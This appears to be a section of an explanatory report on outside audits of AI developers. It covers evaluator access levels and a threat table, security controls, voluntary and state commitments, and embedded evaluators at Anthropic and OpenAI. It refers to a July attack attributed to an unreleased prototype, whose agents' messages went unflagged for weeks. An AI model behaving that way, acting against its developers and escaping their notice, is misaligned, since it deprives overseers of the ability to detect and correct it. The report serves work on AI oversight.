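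Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. At the lowest, they can send it requests and read its answers. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The highest adds access to the weights, the training data and the design documents. More access allows a more accurate assessment but gives an intruder more to steal or alter.

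The report then rates how much each kind of access contributes to particular threats. This selection includes the row that matters most for a training cluster:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Medium | No rating | Medium | Medium |
| Weights and other internals, read only | High | No rating | Medium | No rating |
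| Weights and other internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues single out infrastructure access as the hardest to detect and revoke. They present the ratings as indicative expert judgements, not measurements.

The infrastructure row also omits some of what an overseer of training would want. The report lists specifications of servers, hardware, networks, power and cooling, which help an evaluator understand how a model runs, but not the scheduler's job records or network logs. An auditor could study copies of those records and logs on a separate machine without an account on the cluster, probably at much less risk than the table suggests. She would have to trust that the copies were complete, unless the cluster signed its records or sent them to her as it made them.

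For evaluators who do need direct access, Hurel and colleagues recommend controls of three kinds:

- Technical controls include hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, protected environments for work with weights, and systems that prevent evaluators from taking data away.
- Procedural controls include security screening and training, logs of each evaluator's sessions, and a checklist for ending access.
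- Contracts should require evaluators to report breaches, destroy data afterwards and pass a security assessment before they start.

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and shares responsibility for most of the others. This is practical because the developer administers the machines. But the developer can also use session logs to see which files an auditor opens, and so which problem she may be about to find. It might be fairer for a third party to hold the logs and release them only if somebody suspected a theft.

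The report covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators or law enforcement. A regulator may have legal powers to demand records and would need its own rules for keeping them safe.

### Whether promised audits reach the cluster

OpenAI's report attributes much of the July attack to a prototype that the company never intended to release. An audit that covered only released models would have missed that prototype. To find such problems, auditors need access to models in training and internal use, and preferably to the records of the machines they run on.

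The best-known commitment in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could meet this commitment by having an outsider test a finished product, without any oversight of its research clusters. The accord is also voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

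Illinois lawmakers have taken up outside audits in Senate Bill 315. A state law can impose penalties, unlike a voluntary accord. How much of a cluster's work such a law covers depends on when a developer's duties begin and what the auditor may inspect. A duty that starts at release would leave out internal prototypes. An auditor who may only compare a company's written safety policy with its reports would see the same summaries as the company's leaders, who did not know in May and June how serious the agents' messages were.

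Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period, have the closest access to the cluster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September, and OpenAI promised to follow. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators at Anthropic would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove only details about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

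Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, make narrower assessments and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms extend beyond released models, but they don't by themselves guarantee access to scheduler records or network logs, since a team that assesses risk may never use either. METR could find out whether it has access by asking for the list of jobs that ran on a cluster during a particular week, and it would be free to report a refusal publicly.

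Six reviewers can examine only a small part of what a large developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and expects the reviewers to spend most of their time keeping up. If they divided Anthropic's 9.2 million selected transcripts equally, each would have about 1.5 million to read. They will have to rely on automated searches, ideally including some that Anthropic did not design.

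Financial ties to developers could also limit embedded evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

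When CNBC reported in October, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could make an evaluator's job harder, because employees may know about a problem before any alert is raised. An internal team had seen the agents' messages in May, weeks before any security alert.
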